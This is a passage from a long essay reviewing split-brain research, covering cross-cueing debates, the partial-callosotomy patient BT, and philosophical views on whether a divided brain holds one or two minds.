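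Pinto and colleagues conclude that deliberate, conscious integration survives the surgery, but automatic integration doesn't. They suggest that something abstract crosses between the hemispheres, such as the concept of a circle or the word for it, rather than a detailed image.

The scores are less impressive than they look. DDC's overall scores imply that he got about nine in ten of the X trials right, so he could usually tell an X from a question mark. Once he knew that the answer was a shape, he had a 50 per cent chance of guessing which, rather than the one-in-three chance of guessing among all three possible answers. The score of 58.7 per cent isn't much better than 50. The score of 68.7 per cent is more convincing, but it comes from no more than 48 trials.

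The task may not have required DDC to combine two images, either. He could have named the first shape to himself as soon as it appeared, remembered the word, and said it if a question mark followed. In that case, the experiment is further evidence that his speech had access to simple facts about both sides, which is what needed explaining.

### Could a hemisphere control the hand on its own side?

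The neurologist Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga argued in 2017 that information might have passed between two separately conscious hemispheres. In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues discuss three ways patients could answer correctly without a single conscious subject being in control.

One possible explanation is that the right hemisphere saw a stimulus on the left and moved the right hand itself. Its limited control over the right upper arm might be enough for simple pointing. No information would then have to cross between the hemispheres, so the response would not be delayed. This could explain why, when Pinto's team had patients respond by hand to the colour of a circle, they took no longer with the hand on the opposite side from the circle than with the hand on the same side.

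Two drawings by J.W., the patient who played the guessing game, show how same-side control can look like unified thought. When one hemisphere saw "bow" and the other saw "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had put the two words together. But when his right hemisphere saw "hot" and his left saw "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never drew the food. Apparently each hemisphere had used the hand in turn to draw the word it had seen.

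Pinto and colleagues reply that there is very little evidence that a hemisphere can control the fine movements needed to point with the hand on its own side. De Haan and colleagues say more cautiously that both hemispheres are often active when someone moves one arm, but nobody has proved that one hemisphere alone can deliberately guide the hand on its own side. In any case, Volz and colleagues accept that control of the hands cannot explain why patients could report stimuli on the left aloud.

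### Pathways beneath the cortex

As Rosen explains, Michael Corballis and three colleagues argued in 2018 that both sides of the debate had paid too much attention to cross-cueing and not enough to the connections that surgeons leave intact. They described a "second visual system" that runs from the superior colliculi through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, to the parietal lobes. A small bundle of fibres links the left and right colliculi.

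Such a pathway could plausibly carry information about where something is or how it moves, but not much detail. This matches several things that split-brain patients can do. They can judge whether two slanted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other, one on each side, looked like a single moving dot. It would make sense if DDC could locate a shape with any response but couldn't compare its outline with another.

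It is less clear whether this pathway could carry the identity of a picture, and the two camps disagree about whether identity crossed between the hemispheres at all. According to the abstract of the 2017 paper, the patients recognised the identity of stimuli well above chance throughout the visual field, whichever response they used. Volz and colleagues say that the patient could report the location but not the identity of a stimulus when the response came from the other hemisphere. Some of this disagreement may be about how to describe a score that is poor but better than guessing. The question matters because the more detail crosses, the harder it is to explain the results by a crude signal.

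Brain scans provide some evidence that the hemispheres remain linked. Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues (2024), in *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, scanned six Italian patients for 15 minutes while they rested with their eyes open, 18 to 24 years after completing surgery. Five had lost the whole corpus callosum and one had lost only the rear part. In all six, activity in the early visual areas on the two sides rose and fell together (functional connectivity), as did activity in the auditory areas. Networks involved in more complex thought were often active on only one side. In three patients, activity in each half of the thalamus was also correlated with activity in the opposite auditory cortex, so signals may cross through the thalamus.

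One of the six, P3, is almost certainly DDC. He was the only one to have lost part of the anterior commissure, and Marcantoni and colleagues cite the 2023 experiments as tests of P3. P2 is probably DDV. P2 and P3 were the only patients whose default mode network, which is thought to be involved in thinking about oneself and other people, was active on both sides. It was active on one side in three others, and the researchers did not find it in the sixth. Six patients is a very small sample, but the results raise the possibility that DDC and DDV have more communication between their hemispheres than most split-brain patients.

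However, functional connectivity is only a correlation, and activity in the two hemispheres can be correlated because the same things happen to both. According to a poster at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2026), connectivity between the hemispheres of split-brain patients increased when they watched a film, and not only in sensory and motor areas. Both hemispheres were receiving the same film, so the increase could have occurred without any signal passing between them. A correlation at rest also doesn't show that a pathway could convey information such as "there was a circle on the left".

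### How subtle can a cue be?

Cross-cueing needs no nerve pathway between the hemispheres. Pinto's team ruled out obvious versions by keeping the patients' hands apart. They also argued that a cue could carry only about one bit of information, enough for one yes-or-no answer but too little for most of their tasks.

Volz and Gazzaniga suggested that patients might learn, over many years, to use eye or face movements too small for an observer to notice as cues. Pinto's team had tracked the patients' eyes while the stimulus was on the screen but not while they responded. A slight glance to the left while responding could have signaled to the left hemisphere where the stimulus had been.

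A 1971 experiment clearly illustrates what Volz and Gazzaniga meant. Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard flashed digits from 2 to 9 in the left visual field of L.B., who later gave thumb signals about photographs. He could name the digits correctly, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". When there were only two possible digits, L.B. and another patient, C.C., took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name them on the left than on the right. Volz and colleagues say it is unclear even here whether the signal crossed through slight muscle movements or inside the brain.

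Reaction times can therefore show that an answer took an indirect route. Pinto's team reported reaction times for one experiment with hand responses, but Volz and colleagues point out that the team did not report them for the tasks with spoken answers, where same-side control of the hand could not have helped.

Pinto, Lamme and de Haan replied in *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017). According to Rosen, their main point was that even cross-cueing would not explain why the kind of response made no difference on either side. They thought a pathway beneath the cortex was more likely. In the 2023 paper, Pinto and colleagues add that patients have no reason to develop such strategies, because ordinary eye movements already supply both hemispheres with information. Volz and colleagues disagree, because a driver has to react at once when an obstacle appears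 on one side. Pinto and colleagues also say that a deliberate strategy would be obvious to the patient, and that their patients have not mentioned one. L.B. did notice his own strategy, but one used for many years might no longer feel like a strategy.

Cross-cueing can reasonably explain correct answers on tasks with a few possible answers, including the choice between a circle and a square in the 2023 experiment. But if a cue can be invisible to observers, unnoticed by the patient and almost as fast as normal processing, it can explain nearly any correct answer. Volz and colleagues concede that the lack of a formal definition of cross-cueing is a problem. They suggest recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout an experiment, which would at least limit the ways a cue could go undetected.

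### Why the joint review reached no verdict

Finding the route that carries signals between the hemispheres would not tell us how many conscious subjects there are, because two subjects could exchange signals through the thalamus and a single subject could depend on them. Volz and colleagues think the case for two separate streams of consciousness is already convincing. They cite a 1994 experiment in which split-brain patients searched for a target among other items. The patients were about twice as fast when the items were spread across both sides as when they were all on one side, as if two people were searching. People with intact brains were no faster when the items were spread out.

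This is good evidence that the hemispheres can search independently, but much of the parallel processing in any brain is unconscious. De Haan, Pinto, Lamme, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues therefore distinguish between independent processing and independent decisions. In their 2020 review, they concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say whether consciousness in a split brain is unified or split.

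De Haan and colleagues proposed a test that avoids the problem of both hemispheres controlling the same hand. A patient would freely choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something, and a scanner would detect the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the choices were unrelated, it would be hard to argue that a single subject made them. If they matched, de Haan and colleagues would count this as evidence against two independent agents. This second inference seems weaker, because two hemispheres with the same memories and tastes might often choose the same option.

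### The task repeated with German patients

When the 2017 results came out, Pinto told the University of Amsterdam that he wanted to test more split-brain patients to see whether the findings held up. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting in March 2026, Michael Miller, who co-wrote the 2018 letter with Volz and Gazzaniga, presented work with a new group of patients who had recently had surgery in Bielefeld, Germany. Some of those with complete callosotomies did a computerised version of the 2017 task while an eye tracker monitored their gaze. Miller reports "no indication of a unified control system across hemispheres".

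De Haan spoke in the same session and defended the interpretation of the Italian results, though he worded it more cautiously. In 2017, the team had written that the surgery "does not create" two conscious perceivers. In his abstract for the session, De Haan wrote that it "does not necessarily create" two conscious agents. The new wording allows for the possibility that some patients have one mind and others two.

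Miller's result is hard to assess because he has so far presented it only in an abstract, without trial numbers or scores. Its significance depends heavily on which parts of the task the patients failed. According to the 2020 review, every split-brain patient tested until then could detect and locate stimuli across the whole visual field. If the German patients could not do this, they would be the first known exceptions. If they could, but failed to identify pictures on the left when they answered aloud, the result would be much closer to the classical findings. In bedside tests, Bekir and colleagues found that two of the patients with complete callosotomies could not reliably report numbers on the left, but this required them to identify the numbers, not just detect them.

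The German patients also had surgery more recently, within the last few years, whereas DDC and DDV had at least a decade to adapt. Jarrett suggested in 2017 that the split might be real but temporary. DDC's and DDV's brains might have come to make better use of the remaining pathways, or the two patients might have become very good at cueing themselves. Researchers could investigate this by giving the German patients the same task again in ten years and recording their eyes and muscles while they answer.

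## The patient who kept one centimetre of the corpus callosum

One man in the Bielefeld group, known as BT, still has a small piece of his corpus callosum. His surgeon meant to cut all of it but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, which made it too dangerous to continue. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, about a centimetre of fibres remains at the back, in the splenium.

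If having one mind depends on communication between the hemispheres, BT offers a rare chance to learn how much is enough, because he has far fewer of the usual connections than a healthy person but more than someone with a complete callosotomy. According to the standard map of the corpus callosum, the splenium links the visual areas, so BT should be able to combine what he sees on the two sides, but not what he feels with his two hands.

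### Five tests at the bedside

Bekir and colleagues compared BT with TJ, NR and LJ, who had complete callosotomies. All four patients are right-handed, have their language areas in the left hemisphere, and kept the smaller commissures.

Two of the tests were the raised-finger and household-object tests. In the third, the experimenter lightly touched one of the blindfolded patient's fingers. The patient then indicated the spot with the same hand on uncrossed trials, or the matching spot on the other hand on crossed trials. The fourth was the block test, done with one hand at a time. The left hand counts as uncrossed here because it usually does better, as W.J.'s did. In the last test, the patient closed their eyes and made gestures, such as a thumbs-up, on spoken instruction. Here the right hand counts as uncrossed, because the left hemisphere understands the instruction.

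The table gives the number of correct trials, with uncrossed trials first and crossed trials second.

| Test | BT | TJ | NR | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers | 4/4, 4/4 | 3/3, 0/3 | 4/5, 2/5 | not completed |
| Locating a touch | 10/10, 10/10 | 26/26, 4/30 | 7/8, 3/8 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Naming objects by touch | 5/5, 4/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 5/5, 3/5 | 4/5, 1/5 |
| Copying block patterns | 8/8, 8/8 | 5/6, 0/2 | 8/8, 8/8 | not tested |
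| Gestures on instruction | 6/6, 6/6 | 3/3, 4/12 | 6/6, 5/6 | 3/4, 0/3 |

BT made one mistake in these 66 trials, when he failed to name an object in his left hand. He could also compare the two sides of his visual field. When the experimenter held up fingers on both sides at once, BT was right 9 times out of 10 about whether the numbers were the same, while NR was right 4 times out of 10.

TJ had only one trial with an object in her left hand, because she insisted she felt nothing there. Yet when the experimenter touched that hand, she could find the spot with her left thumb every time. Evidently the sensation reached her right hemisphere but not her left, which did the talking. In the block test, she couldn't even arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

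### Calculating the disconnection score

Bekir and colleagues give each patient a disconnection score, which is the proportion of uncrossed trials the patient got right minus the same proportion for crossed trials. For touch, BT scores 10/10 − 10/10 = 0, TJ scores 26/26 − 4/30 = 0.87, NR scores 0.5 and LJ scores 0.75. For speech, they average the scores for counting fingers and naming objects, which gives (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1 for BT and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for TJ.

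A score of 1 is supposed to mean full disconnection, but a fully disconnected patient can still score below 1 by guessing correctly. TJ was choosing among four fingers, so by guessing she would get about a quarter of the crossed trials right and score about 0.75. Her 0.87 probably reflects some unlucky guesses rather than a deeper split. Eight trials are too few to tell whether NR scored 0.5 because some information crossed or because he guessed well.

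The small number of trials matters much less for BT's successes than for the other patients' failures. BT had five fingers to choose from in the touch test, so his chance of guessing right ten times in a row was about one in ten million. But a patient with only three crossed trials has to get all three right to do better than chance by the team's criterion, so two out of three would count as a disconnection. The object test is the least convincing, because BT counts as integrated for naming four of the five objects in his left hand, while NR counts as disconnected for naming three.

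A perfect score on an easy test can also hide a deficit. Nobody timed the answers, so BT might have been slower on crossed trials. Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have been too crude to show what the front of the corpus callosum contributes. They did show that BT can report, compare and act on simple facts from either side, including facts about touch that, according to the standard map, he should not be able to transfer.

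### Scans of BT at rest

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports the same group's measurements of functional connectivity in BT and five other adults. According to Petrova's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (2025), four of the six had complete callosotomies, one kept about 62 per cent of the corpus callosum, and BT kept about 10 per cent. The team scanned the patients at rest and compared their brain activity with that of 100 healthy adults.

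The researchers measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together, whether large networks, such as those for attention, spanned both sides, and whether the overall rhythms of the two hemispheres were in sync. In the patients with complete callosotomies, most networks stayed largely on one side and the hemispheres' rhythms fell out of sync. BT's results were nearly identical to those of the healthy adults on all these measures, even in networks whose direct connections his surgeon had cut.

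So did the patient who kept 62 per cent. That result is less surprising, because surgeons cut from front to back in both partial cases, so this patient kept the sections that carry touch as well as vision. The evidence challenging the standard map comes almost entirely from BT.

Michael Miller, one of the senior researchers, told Fernandez that some of BT's networks seem to follow an unusual route from the front of the brain to the back, where they may cross through the remaining fibres. *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Roland, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) had already suggested a similar detour in a larger group. The researchers scanned 22 people with epilepsy before and one day after surgery. Sixteen had complete callosotomies, and six kept the splenium. The operation cut the fibres between the frontal lobes in both groups, but activity in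 the two lobes stayed better correlated in people who kept the splenium. Roland and colleagues suggest that areas at the back, which still had direct links, acted as hubs for the areas at the front.

However, the detour did not preserve everything in those six patients. Correlation between the visual areas hardly changed, while correlation between the areas for touch and movement fell about as much as it did after a complete callosotomy. The standard map predicts this pattern. In CRC 1451's *Project B06* (2025), the Cologne members of the team that studied BT conclude that their findings "refute a strict structure–function correspondence". A safer conclusion is that the map describes the first day after surgery well but describes BT poorly six years later.

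### Time, age and earlier patients

BT had much longer to adapt before testing than the patients he is compared with. Bekir and colleagues first tested him 70 months after his operation and gave him the full set of tests at about 87 months. They tested TJ after 34 months, LJ after 26 and NR after six. Since nobody tested BT soon after surgery, we don't know whether he lost the ability to transfer touch and regained it, or never lost it.

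The patients also differed in age at surgery: BT was 22, NR 18, TJ 49 and LJ 57. NR had the mildest disconnection of the three complete cases even though the team tested him soonest. His family said he had practised tasks like the block test, but that would not explain why his other scores also showed milder disconnection. Perhaps younger brains adapt better, in which case BT's age may have helped him too.

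Time alone is unlikely to explain BT's performance. DDC, the Italian patient who could respond to either side with either hand, still couldn't compare shapes across the midline more than ten years after his callosotomy. In *The disconnection syndrome*, Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994) found that J.W., the patient who played the guessing game, still couldn't compare digits across the midline about 13 years after his surgery. Bekir and colleagues point out that all four of their patients kept the pathways beneath the cortex, yet only BT passed every test. So the remaining splenium probably matters, but it may need years to take over work that other fibres used to do.

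Earlier patients who kept only the splenium give some support to this explanation. One, tested two to six months after surgery, could transfer visual information but nothing else. *Interhemispheric Integration* (Gazzaniga, 1988) includes another, J.Kn., who could transfer visual but not tactile information. Doctors believed that J.Kn. had a complete callosotomy until a scan revealed the splenium. Gazzaniga later recalled that the tests probably took place within a year of the operation. A third patient, D.B., reportedly had trouble recognising objects across the hands, but could name three-quarters of the objects in the left hand, close to BT's score.

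Bekir and colleagues also suggest that J.Kn. may have kept fewer fibres than BT, too few for the brain to reorganise around. But Gazzaniga described J.Kn.'s splenium as "clearly intact", and BT has only part of his, so time seems the better explanation in this case.

This explanation does not work for V.P., a woman with a few spared fibres in both the splenium and the rostrum, at the front. Seymour and colleagues tested her 13 years after she began her two-stage surgery, asking her whether two digits were the same. She was right at least 97 per cent of the time when both digits were on one side, but on only about 52 per cent of 430 trials when they were on opposite sides, which is no better than guessing. V.P. had fibres in the right place and twice as long as BT to adapt, so the number of fibres may well matter after all.

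Direct evidence that the brain reorganises after this surgery is also thin. Roland and colleagues scanned three of their patients again between two and seven years later, and the correlation between their hemispheres had not recovered. Only one of the three had kept the splenium, and that patient was two years old at surgery and sedated for the second scan, so the comparison with BT is weak. Skinner, Volz and colleagues (2026), in *Interhemispheric EEG connectivity before and after callosotomy*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of BT, LJ and a third patient. They suggest that connectivity depends on both how complete the cut is and the time since surgery, but their results don't clearly separate the two. Electrodes within a hemisphere shared more of their activity than electrodes on opposite sides in every recording except one, taken from LJ 57 days after his complete callosotomy,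 when we might have expected the largest difference.

Miller suspects that most of the reorganisation happens in the first year, and his team has begun to follow patients over time. If a new patient with a centimetre of splenium failed the touch test at two months and passed it at two years, that would be much clearer evidence of reorganisation than further tests of BT could provide.

### Two disconnected hemispheres watching the same film

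Even in the patients with complete callosotomies, who failed the bedside tests, activity in the two hemispheres remained somewhat correlated in the areas for sensation and movement. To find out how, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026, *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*) scanned eight patients, six with complete and two with partial callosotomies, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. The correlation rose during the film, even outside these areas, but this could have happened because both hemispheres were responding to the same scenes, so correlation alone does not measure communication between them.

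This does not undermine the comparison between BT and the complete callosotomy patients. Even without a film, the hemispheres share some influences, such as scanner noise and brainstem signals that make the whole cortex more or less alert. But these influences also reached the complete callosotomy patients, whose hemispheres were much less correlated than BT's. Something else must explain the difference, and the most obvious candidate is the remaining piece of splenium.

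It is harder to say what crosses through the remaining centimetre. If the visual areas on the two sides exchange signals directly, and each then influences the frontal lobe on its own side, activity in the two frontal lobes would rise and fall together even if neither received any specific information from the other. BT's scans alone can't distinguish this from a real exchange between the frontal lobes. His touch results are more informative, because he could not have found the matching finger ten times in a row unless information about which finger it was had reached the other side of his brain.

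Identifying one of five fingers takes only about 2.3 bits of information, and a tenth of the corpus callosum would contain about 20 million fibres if they were evenly packed. That is enough fibres, but it is surprising that fibres thought to serve vision can carry information about touch. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the fibres may carry something more abstract than the sensation itself. They also mention recent evidence that the splenium connects to the temporal lobes as well as the visual areas.

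### Koch's sudden split

Integrated information theory predicts that consciousness splits suddenly when the whole brain has less integrated information than one hemisphere alone. Christof Koch, in his abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, treats BT as support for this prediction. In his view, TJ, NR and LJ are past this point and BT is not.

This change would be abrupt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the left hemisphere alone has a value of 10, the right has 9, and the whole has 14 before surgery. When the cut has lowered the whole's value to 10.1, there is still one mind. Cutting a few more fibres lowers it to 9.9, and then there are two minds, although the traffic between the hemispheres has hardly changed.

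This makes BT's test results much less relevant than they seem. Bedside tests measure whether information crosses between the hemispheres, and almost as much would cross just after consciousness splits as just before. A patient slightly past the threshold could presumably still match touches across the hands. Integrated information theory also allows for separate minds that influence each other. BT's success shows that his hemispheres communicate well, but showing that they have more integrated information together than apart would require a calculation that nobody can do.

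Koch's prediction that a threshold exists somewhere was also very hard to falsify, so BT's case doesn't support it much. Koch can place the threshold below one centimetre because BT did not show a full disconnection syndrome, but he could have placed it above one centimetre if BT had.

Bekir and colleagues also propose a threshold, but theirs concerns behaviour. They note that complex systems often absorb gradual damage with no visible effect until they suddenly fail, and suggest that a brain may need a minimum number of fibres to reorganise. Their proposal does not depend on any view about minds. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* discusses the view, held by some philosophers, that even a completely split brain has unified experience and that the surgery divides only access to it. If this view is right, BT and TJ both have unified experience and differ only in their access to it.

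Another possibility is that unity comes in degrees, so that each lost fibre leaves a person's experience slightly less unified. BT shows no deficit after losing 90 per cent of his corpus callosum, but that does not rule this out. A healthy corpus callosum may have far more capacity than these tasks need, so most of it could disappear before any test revealed a loss.

The idea of degrees fits some other patients rather well. Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*, describe a woman who is almost certainly V.P. When they flashed "break" to one hemisphere and "fast" to the other, she drew a breakfast. She combined the two words on every such trial, while a patient with a complete callosotomy never did. Yet she could not tell whether two objects on opposite sides had the same colour, size, shape or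 number. Another of Gazzaniga's patients, E.B., lost the rear half of her corpus callosum. Two years later, when he touched her right hand, she could find the matching spot on her left, but when he touched her left hand, she could not find the spot on her right.

The hemispheres of V.P. and E.B. are partly connected. Supporters of integrated information theory would have to say that each patient has either one mind that uses some of its information badly, or two minds that share part of what they know. The theory permits both descriptions, and the patients' behaviour doesn't favour either. Someone who believes in degrees of unity can describe the results more directly, but that doesn't prove that experience itself comes in degrees.

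Another part of Koch's argument is easier to test. He finds it striking that BT's remaining fibres are at the back, because he believes everyday experience arises in the cortex at the back of the brain. If he is right, a centimetre of fibres at the front should not be enough to maintain a single mind. The evidence from patients with fibres at the front is mixed. *Partial section of the corpus callosum* (1989) describes a 30-year-old woman who lost the rear half to surgery for a malformed blood vessel. Her signs of disconnection disappeared within eight months, but E.B.'s did not. Both women kept the entire front half, however, so neither is a fair comparison with BT.

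The closest counterpart may be D.R., whom Seymour and colleagues tested along with J.W. and V.P. Her only spared fibres were a few in the rostrum, and she could not compare digits on opposite sides. But she did no better than chance even when both digits were on the left, so her right hemisphere may have been unable to do the task.

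## How many conscious subjects a split brain contains

Sperry counted two minds in a split brain and Eccles counted one, while Koch thinks one becomes two when a surgeon cuts a few fibres too many. The philosopher Thomas Nagel doubted that any number was right. In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971), he considered five ways to count a patient's minds and rejected them all:

- There is one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right hemisphere is an unconscious automaton. Nagel thought the right hemisphere's behaviour was too elaborate and too purposeful for that, and that being unable to speak is no reason to think it unconscious.
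- There is one mind, in the left hemisphere, and the right has some stray conscious states that belong to no mind. But these states are not stray. The right hemisphere's perceptions and intentions fit together so well that we would attribute them to a mind if the left hemisphere were missing.
- There are two minds, and one of them can talk. This fits the experiments, but outside them the patient behaves so much like one person that Nagel saw no good reason to divide the behaviour between two.
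- There is one mind, with oddly disconnected contents from both hemispheres. Nagel could not make sense of this, because we expect someone who has two experiences at once to notice simple relations between them, such as whether two shapes match.
- There is one mind in ordinary life and two during experiments. Nagel called this ad hoc, since an experiment changes nothing in the patient's anatomy. Even during the experiment, most of what the patient does is unified.

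Nagel concluded that these patients have no whole number of minds. He also reasoned that if two minds can work together so smoothly that nobody notices, perhaps everyone has two. And since surgery could in principle separate vision from hearing or speech, each hemisphere might contain several. He suggested that the idea of a single person may one day seem quaint, though we may be unable to give it up whatever we learn about the brain.

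His conclusion holds only if all five objections succeed, and most later answers defend one of the counts against the objection to it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prominent neuropsychologists have often favoured two minds, while most philosophers have resisted this view, some worried about the moral and legal consequences of two subjects in one body.

To compare the answers, suppose a patient whose speech depends on her left hemisphere looks at the centre of a screen. "Hot" flashes on the left and "dog" on the right. She says she saw "dog", but her left hand picks out a picture of a flame, ignoring pictures of a dog and of a sausage in a bun. (J.W. saw the same two words and drew both with his left hand, so real patients can be less tidy.)

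### Two streams of consciousness

The two-streams view divides the patient's experiences at any moment into two groups, or streams. She has all the experiences within a stream together, but none of them together with any experience in the other stream. Her experience of "hot" belongs to one stream and her experience of "dog" to the other.

Bayne rejects this view, but *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* gives a good argument for it. If someone experiences "hot" and "dog" together, she presumably has an experience of both words, even if she never thinks of the food. The patient gives no sign of such an experience, in speech or with either hand. Bayne and Chalmers had suggested that she might have it but be unable to use it, because people who glimpse a grid of letters seem to see more of them than they can name. Bayne later pointed out that split-brain patients, unlike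 these people, don't say they saw more than they can name.

The main difficulty for the view that a split brain contains two streams of consciousness is that too much information crosses between the hemispheres. N.G., one of Sperry's patients, could not match a pattern she felt with her right hand to one she saw on the left, but she could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right. Most patients can also combine information about size and motion across the midline. A defender of the two-stream view can reply that each stream has its own experience of the information that crosses. This copying would also explain why patients seem unified in daily life, since both hemispheres soon see the same surroundings.

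Bayne doubts that one subject can have two identical experiences at the same time, because we normally identify an experience by what it is like, when it occurs and whose it is. This objection doesn't apply if the streams belong to two subjects, who would be like two people looking at the same kitchen. His other objection applies whether there is one subject or two. The two streams would still differ in their thoughts, moods and intentions, which should cause more conflict than we see.

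Schechter replies that it isn't clear what conflicting intentions would look like in a shared body, and that conjoined twins show how well two agents can coordinate. She also thinks researchers know too little about patients' daily lives to say that conflict is rare. She found only one study, from 1985, in which observers followed patients around. All six behaved oddly in ways that seemed to result from the surgery, and the researchers tentatively suggested that conflict between the hemispheres might explain some of it.

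### One stream that switches sides

The psychologist Jerre Levy originally took her experiments with composite faces to show that each hemisphere saw a different face. She later changed her mind because, when one hemisphere answered, the patient gave no sign, in words or facial expression, that the other disagreed. This would be surprising if the other hemisphere had seen a different face.

Bayne develops her later view into his switch model, in which consciousness moves between the hemispheres as attention does, and usually only one hemisphere contributes to it at a time. When the experimenter asks the patient what she saw, her attention shifts to the left hemisphere and she experiences "dog". When she has to point with her left hand, it shifts to the right and she experiences "hot". By then the word has left the screen, so her right hemisphere must have stored it unconsciously. She never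 experiences the two words at the same time, so her consciousness is never divided.

In one experiment that fits this model, six patients could report letters or digits shown on either side alone, but missed many when they appeared on both sides at once. Other researchers concluded that the separated hemispheres cannot choose two actions independently at the same time. The thalamus, which the surgery does not divide, might do the switching.

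Patients hardly ever notice these switches, which is odd. Bayne suggests that the switches may be rare outside the laboratory, with the left hemisphere in charge most of the time. He also thinks that brain damage can keep patients from noticing its effects. In one experiment, patients who ignored the left side of things after brain damage described the cathedral square in Milan. When they imagined standing with their backs to the cathedral, they left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing it, they named those buildings, left out the ones they had just described, and did not seem troubled. Bayne admits that he cannot fully explain why split-brain patients don't notice the switches.

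A bigger problem for Bayne is the evidence that both hemispheres are conscious at once. Some of Sperry's patients, for example, frowned or shook their heads at their own spoken answers. Bayne thinks the right hemisphere is conscious because it does too much to be an automaton. If it does equally clever things while the left is talking, the same argument suggests that both are conscious together, which would make it hard for him to call the head-shaking unconscious. His best reply is that the right hemisphere does its most impressive work when it has the patient's full attention, which might be true but needs testing.

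### Two experiences that share a third

Suppose a siren sounds while the words are on the screen. On the two-streams view, the patient has two experiences of the siren, one with "hot" and one with "dog". The philosopher Michael Lockwood proposed another possibility, called partial unity, in which the patient has one experience of the siren. She has it together with "hot" and also together with "dog", but she does not have "hot" and "dog" together. Similarly, two people can each be a half-sibling of a third without being related to each other.

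Partial unity suits patients who can combine some kinds of information but not others, and Bayne concedes that the raw findings favour it over two streams. But he objects that it may not be coherent. We can't imagine what it is like to be a bat, but we easily grasp the idea that it is like something. Bayne thinks even that idea is hard to grasp in the case of partial unity, because our own experience seems to show that if two experiences are each joined to a third, they are joined to each other. Lockwood himself had doubts about whether partial unity is coherent.

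However, our intuitions about how experiences join come from having intact brains, in which partial unity may never arise, so they are poor evidence about split brains. Salisbury (2023) defends partial unity as a real possibility and argues that resistance to it is more conceptual than empirical. Some of the evidence is also disputed. The philosopher Susan Hurley drew on a study of patients who could judge which of two stimuli on opposite sides was higher, but not whether they were the same. Marcel disputes her interpretation in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?*. Such a judgement might need only a crude unconscious signal from the other side, which would make it weak evidence about which experiences the patient has together.

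### Unity through the outside world

The philosophers Charles Marks and Michael Tye accept the count that Nagel called ad hoc, with one mind in daily life and two during experiments. They do not explain how an experiment could divide a mind without changing the brain. In *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, Downey (2017) offers an explanation based on an idea of Hurley's. Tilting the head can bring the same object into view for both hemispheres, which is roughly what the corpus callosum would have done by sending a signal. Hurley argued that if someone did this automatically, the movement could be part of what unifies their perception. Downey thinks split-brain patients learn to do it. On this account, the experimenter removes this link by making the patient stare at one point and flashing the words too briefly for her to look around, and her perception divides. If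 the words stayed up, she would look around and read "hot dog" as one subject.

This answers Nagel's complaint that nothing relevant changes during an experiment. But Downey defines consciousness by its role in guiding action, thought and report, and it is much less clear that movements could unify experience in the sense of what it is like to have it. Wafa's theory has the same problem, since two people can influence each other through the outside world without sharing a mind.

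### Two thinkers who make one person

Three plausible statements cannot all be true: a split-brain patient has two minds, a split-brain patient is one person, and every person has exactly one mind. Schechter rejects the third.

Schechter calls the two thinkers R and L. On her account, R is roughly the whole patient minus the left hemisphere, and L is roughly the whole patient minus the right, so neither is just a hemisphere. Each therefore resembles someone who has had a hemispherectomy, and we already know that such people think.

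Schechter's argument for two thinkers starts from the claim that thinking consists of mental states affecting each other in characteristic ways. Seeing something normally makes a person believe it is there. A belief can also lead to a perception, but indirectly, through an action, as when someone who believes her hairbrush is under the bed looks there and sees it. After the surgery, she argues, states in the same hemisphere still affect each other directly, while states in different hemispheres mostly do so through action and perception. When R sees "hot" and chooses the flame, L finds out about "hot" only by looking at the picture in the left hand, much as another person in the room would.

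R and L are nonetheless one person, because neither can tell itself apart from the other. L may say "I didn't mean to do that" about the flame, but never "she did it". People normally distinguish themselves from others partly by having a body that only they control and feel from the inside, but R and L share one. Schechter thinks a person must be able to see themselves as the object of other people's thoughts, as they do when embarrassed. R can be embarrassed in front of the experimenter but not in front of L, so the two cannot relate to each other as separate people.

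One objection is that some states affect each other directly across the hemispheres, through structures beneath the cortex. Schechter accepts this but replies that two minds need not be completely separate. She mentions Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus. There is some evidence that one twin can see what the other is looking at, yet they are clearly two thinkers. Schechter also limits her claim to certain patients, including P.S., J.W., L.B. and V.P., and thinks it is probably false of N.G. Including V.P. is surprising if she is the woman who drew a breakfast from "break" and "fast", because that woman seems to have combined the words before she drew anything.

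The claim that R and L are one person faces another difficulty. In an online discussion of Schechter's account, the philosopher Luke Roelofs asked what would happen if a patient read about it and began to wonder which of the two thinkers she was. Schechter allows that R and L could distinguish themselves in theory, but says they lack the immediate, everyday ability to do so. Still, if that ability matters so much, it is strange that a patient might come closer to being two people by reading philosophy. This difficulty matters less than it seems for counting subjects of experience, because Schechter counts two subjects in these patients and uses "one person" to describe how the two relate to each other and to everyone else.

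### Conscious hemispheres in a conscious whole

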